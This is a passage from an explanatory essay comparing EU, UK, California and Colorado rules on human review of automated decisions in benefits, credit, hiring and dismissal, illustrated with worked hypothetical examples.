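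The accused then had to bear the cost of finding that evidence, which changed whom it was worthwhile to accuse. Suppose an agency has 100 people's files, each showing a mismatch. Ten of these people owe 1,000 dollars each, and the other 90 owe nothing. If investigating each file costs 300 dollars, the agency would spend 30,000 dollars to recover 10,000, so a sensible manager would look for stronger cases instead.

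Now suppose the agency can send each person an automated letter demanding 1,000 dollars, at a cost of one dollar per letter. It collects 10,000 dollars from the people who owe it. If 30 of the other 90 never see the letter or can't find their old payslips, it also collects 30,000 dollars from people who owe nothing. The agency's accounts don't separate the two amounts, so the scheme looks four times as successful as it is.

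Notice and appeals determine how many of the 90 innocent people end up paying. If the letters are clear, reach everyone and include a phone number, perhaps only five will pay. Requiring an official to approve each demand might not reduce that number at all, unless the official has to look for evidence beyond the mismatch. But it would make each demand more expensive, and so discourage the agency from sending the weakest ones.

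Scale makes these problems worse. A careless investigator can wrongly accuse a few hundred people before a colleague notices, whereas the averaging rule affected hundreds of thousands. The stakes were also high, because someone on unemployment benefit can't easily repay thousands of dollars first and dispute the debt later.

### A test that no examiner marks

Large scale and the absence of a human aren't enough to make a system unfair. In Great Britain, learner drivers must pass a computer-marked theory test. Car drivers must answer at least 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly. They also watch video clips and click when they see a hazard developing, and the software gives no points for a clip if the clicks seem random or patterned. No examiner considers a candidate's case before she fails. Failing delays her licence, and she could lose a job that involves driving, but hardly anyone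 argues that a human should mark the test.

One reason is that the questions come close to measuring whether she knows the rules of the road, which is what the authorities want to know. She can also study those rules beforehand, and she learns the result soon after the test. If the software mistakes her honest clicks for a pattern, she can pay a modest fee and try again after a few working days. Most people would accept that inconvenience for a cheap and consistent test. They would probably object if a single failure barred her from driving for life.

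The test also puts the burden of proof on the candidate, as Robodebt did on benefit recipients. That seems fair because she knows in advance what she must show and can prepare. The student with the summer job had no such warning and needed evidence her former employer might have thrown away. A multiple-choice test would be a poor guide to how well someone drives, so a human examiner still sits beside the learner in the practical test and watches her drive.

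The passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket is in a worse position than the learner driver. Paying cash is a weak proxy for smuggling, nobody warned her that it might count against her, and she can't make up for a missed flight to her father's bedside by trying again later. She is still better off than Martin was, as long as an officer can hear her explanation before deciding whether to search her.

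## What the law requires of the human in the decision

If software rejects a job applicant, her rights depend on where she applied. One law forbids the employer from leaving the decision to software unless an exception applies, while another allows this if a person will reconsider the decision when she asks. Lawmakers must choose which decisions to regulate, and whether a human must consider the case before the decision takes effect or only after a complaint.

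### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't define "solely", but regulators and courts have taken it to cover decisions with only token human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) accordingly defines such decisions as those without meaningful human involvement.

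In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects as a ban, so companies must comply even if nobody complains. The Court treated the loan applicant's credit score as a decision, so the ban can also cover the credit agency that produced the score if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ban has exceptions for decisions where automation is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises it, and where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so that automation could count as necessary even if a human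 could have made the decision.

Article 22 therefore combines two of the positions. Its ban reflects the view that people are owed a human decision, while its exceptions are closer to the view that they are owed a way to contest an automated one. Anyone who holds the first view on grounds of dignity may find it odd that an applicant can give up the protection by ticking a box, especially if she needs the loan.

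Police work falls under separate rules from the GDPR. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU Court of Justice required a person to review every automated match for airline passengers. A flagged passenger therefore gets a human check before the police act, without having to ask for it, while under the GDPR a borrower may get one only after the bank has refused her and she has objected.

### What a company has to explain

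The Austrian credit case in which the Advocate General wanted an accessible explanation ended in 2025 with the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

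The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person affected how much different data would have changed the result. But an agency could choose a counterfactual that she can't dispute. The Court also requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, which gives her an argument against such a selective answer.

An agency that claims a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, still has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know.

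The judgment comes close to what Vredenburgh and Citron ask for, but it covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. If a bank employee seriously considers the score along with other evidence, the customer may have no right under this ruling to learn how the agency calculated it, even if the score was the main reason the bank rejected her application.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system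 must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements generally don't oblige a person to consider each case. An employer could meet Article 14 with a supervisor who watches a dashboard and can switch the system off, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid the system's rejections. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police and border authorities, whose mistakes could get someone detained.

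Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, this one doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated, so she would still have it if a loan officer carefully reviewed the system's output.

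In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley lists later deadlines, new prohibitions, clarifications of scope and simplifications among the changes. The delay probably matters most to someone facing an automated decision. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The delay covers Article 14, but it is less clear whether it covers Article 86, which depends on the same list of high-risk systems but is in a different part of the Act.

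The AI Act partly reflects the same distrust as Green's proposals, since it requires developers to assess a system's risks and accuracy before they sell it. But it also relies on human oversight, which Green considers the wrong safeguard. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require anyone to show that they catch the system's errors.

### Permission with safeguards in the UK

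The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The old restriction still applies mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. According to the ICO, an organisation may use such data in a solely automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or a law requires or authorises it. In the last two cases, the organisation must also meet a condition of substantial public interest.

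This is the second position in almost pure form. The software may decide, and the person gets information and a chance to object. The four safeguards disappear, however, once a human is meaningfully involved, so a great deal depends on what "meaningful" means. The ICO expects the human to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
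- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The human must do this for every person the organisation makes a decision about, before applying the decision and while it can still be changed. A bank that sets credit limits automatically, and has staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it, doesn't meet the test. Spot checks don't meet it either, because they leave some cases unchecked.

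The criteria don't require the human to look for new evidence. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to give her a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, though the example doesn't mention anyone asking her why she was late. The manager could therefore satisfy the regulator without learning, for example, that she had been taking her father to hospital.

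The ICO's guidance was apparently still unfinished in November 2026. The ICO updated the draft in March and closed its consultation on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected to appear in 2026. But the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

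### Green, amber and red applicants

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers who automated their hiring mistakenly thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. But while managers often read the applications of high scorers, they were unlikely to look at the answers, or even the scores, of people further down. A manager could therefore weigh up one applicant and reject another for the same job with only a click.

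Some employers reject applicants without anyone even clicking to approve the decision. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

In the ICO's clearest example of what it calls rubber-stamping, software marks candidates green, amber or red, and the manager glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A harder case would be a manager who does somewhat more. Suppose 400 people apply to a supermarket, and software scores their written answers, marking 60 green, 140 amber and 200 red. The manager reads the green and amber applications properly. She also opens every red one, but spends about 15 seconds on it and usually clicks "reject". She has moved three red candidates to the interview stage, and the rejections go out overnight.

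She acts in time, before the emails go out, when she can still change any result. The three candidates she rescued show that she also has the authority to do so. If head office required a written reason for every rescue but none for a rejection, she would have less authority in practice than she has formally.

The criterion about training is harder to meet. Suppose the supermarket taught her how to use the dashboard but never told her that the software tends to mark down short answers. She would then assume that a low score meant a poor applicant, when the applicant might only have written briefly. An hour of training could correct this.

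She also has to assess the case and take the relevant data into account, and the process probably fails this requirement. If she reads 240 words a minute, she gets through about 60 in 15 seconds, a tenth of a 600-word application. She may notice an impressive job title, which could explain the three rescues, but she won't reach a sentence near the end explaining that the applicant left his last job to care for his mother. For most red candidates, then, the score determines the outcome. Their rejections are solely automated even though she opened every file, so the supermarket owes them the four safeguards.

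The ICO says employers can either involve a human meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Reading all 200 red applications in full would take over eight hours. If the supermarket openly automated the rejections and one rejected candidate in ten asked for a human, spending ten minutes on each request would take less than three and a half hours. This would take less staff time and be more honest than the present arrangement, but it would help only the people who ask. It could also be unlawful if the software draws on sensitive data, which is easy to overlook when applicants write freely and the man who cared for his mother, for example, might also mention his own depression.

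The supermarket's present routine takes 50 minutes. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently, and the time required may be one reason.

### California's corroborating manager

California has chosen to require human involvement in advance, but only for dismissals and discipline. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes, and signed a new one, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and a guarantee of human oversight.

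The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) is more modest. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use it if the human can't do so or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice that the employer relied mainly on software and that a human reviewed the decision. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

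The human may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 45 minutes on three days. Her manager opens the scanner log, sees the same gaps, and confirms the result. But she was helping a new colleague whose scanner had broken. The manager could have learned this from a witness. The bill lists witness interviews as one possible kind of evidence but doesn't require any. An earlier version required "an independent investigation" whenever software assisted in such a decision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

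Lawmakers also weakened the bill in other ways. The earlier version would have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input, while the final one mentions online customer reviews as possible corroboration. The bill now protects an "employee" rather than a "worker", and it no longer requires human corroboration before a company deactivates someone's account. It would probably not protect drivers who work through an app as independent contractors, like many of those Uber suspended in Europe. Lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue for damages, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer could easily afford.

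Once someone shows in a legal case that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This provision is stronger than anything comparable in Article 22.

SB 947 shares the aims of the view that people are owed a human decision, but its requirements are closer to the kind of sign-off that Green criticises. Susienka wants a person to take up the decision as their own, and would hardly accept a manager who confirms a log by checking it against the same log.

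California's new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect earlier, on 1 January 2027, and cover loans, housing, education and health care as well as jobs. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A covered business must give notice before using software that replaces human decision-making, explain the logic on request, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. These duties do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules are therefore closer to the UK's than to SB 947, and mainly reflect the second position.

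### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one about notices and individual rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The old law would have required companies to manage the risks of their systems and assess their impact, which is part of what critics like Green want. Companies complained about the burden, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. The replacement moved Colorado from the fourth of the four positions towards the second.

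The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about matters such as a job, a loan, a home or public benefits. This means that the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking the applicants. The company must announce beforehand that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. That person may then correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

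The Colorado General Assembly sets a fairly demanding standard for the reviewer, who must have training and authority, understand the main factors behind the output, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default" to the system's output. In the warehouse case, a reviewer who checked only the scanner log would have trouble meeting this standard if the colleague with the broken scanner was willing to explain what happened.

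But the review comes after the decision, and a company could try to refuse it as not "commercially reasonable." A landlord might argue that paying someone to reconsider hundreds of refused tenants costs too much. The law also doesn't require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. An applicant can make a lender delete a debt she has repaid, but she can't make the lender recalculate her score, except by asking for the review. And the law excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so it might not help someone like Martin, whom Michigan's software accused of fraud.

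The attorney general has to finish the detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies won't have enough time and asks for another twelve months. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who gets no review can complain but can't sue under it.

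The Colorado law also refers to an older American rule that comes closer to the third position than any other rule discussed here. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons on request, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. A lender's federal notice can count towards its duties in Colorado if it contains the necessary information. Someone who wants humans and algorithms to meet the same standard might ask why only borrowers have this right to reasons, when a manager can also reject a job applicant on a hunch.

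### How a token human removes the protection

If a law imposes duties only on solely automated decisions, a company can avoid them by adding a human reviewer, even a poor one. The company saves the cost of notices, explanations and appeals, and pays only for a few seconds of the reviewer's time. An employee dismissed this way may be worse off than if nobody had reviewed the decision, because the outcome is the same but she has fewer rights.

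Most of these laws are meant to prevent this by not counting token human involvement. The table shows what each law would require when an employer uses software to help dismiss someone, assuming the law covers both the employer and the system.

| | Nobody looks at the case | Someone just clicks "approve" | Someone weighs the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban, or safeguards under an exception | The same | Nothing |
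| UK rules | Four safeguards | The same | Nothing |
| California's privacy rules | Notice, explanation, and often an opt-out or appeal | The same | Nothing |
| California's SB 947 | Forbidden | Forbidden without corroboration | Notice, if the software was the main basis |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation, if the employer used the output |
| Colorado's new law | Notice, description, and review on request | The same | The same, if the output affected the outcome |

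Legally, an employer gains nothing by having a manager just click "approve", but the employer decides for itself which column it is in, and the employee can't see how long her manager spent on the file. Under the first three laws, an employer that wrongly puts itself in the last column also won't send the notice that might have led her to question that choice. An employer can make this mistake honestly, since most of the employers the ICO spoke to seem to have believed that their managers were making the decisions.

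SB 947 has a similar weakness, despite its rule on the burden of proof. The employee gets a notice only if the employer accepts that it relied "primarily" on software, and the bill defines neither that word nor "solely". If a manager receives a recommendation to dismiss an employee, reads the employee's personnel file for five minutes and agrees, the manager could plausibly describe the software as either the main basis for the decision or one factor among several.

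Colorado's privacy rules, which let people opt out of certain profiling, divide human involvement more finely. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes three cases under them. A company must honor the opt-out if the processing is solely automated or "human reviewed", but may refuse if it is "human involved", which requires a person to consider the data meaningfully and have the authority to change the outcome. The middle category is useful because it explicitly covers decisions that a person merely clicks to approve. But people outside the company still can't tell which category a decision belongs to.

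Good records would help show whether a person really considered each case. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and a log showing that a manager rejected 200 people at 15-second intervals would be hard to defend. But the log is useful only if somebody looks at it, and a regulator is unlikely to inspect every supermarket.

Colorado's law and Article 86 base the duties on the software's influence, which removes more of the incentive to add a token reviewer. A company can't avoid the duties by having someone approve decisions without much thought, and it is much easier to establish whether software ranked the applicants than whether a manager really thought about them. But a company under Colorado's law also gains little legal protection from adding a careful reviewer, because it owes the same notices and later review whether or not someone read the file first. An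 employer that now pays managers to read every application could stop, let the software reject people, and reconsider only those who ask. That may do no harm if the managers add more errors than they correct. But if they catch many of the software's mistakes, the change would leave out people who never ask for review, including those who assume a manager has already read their application.
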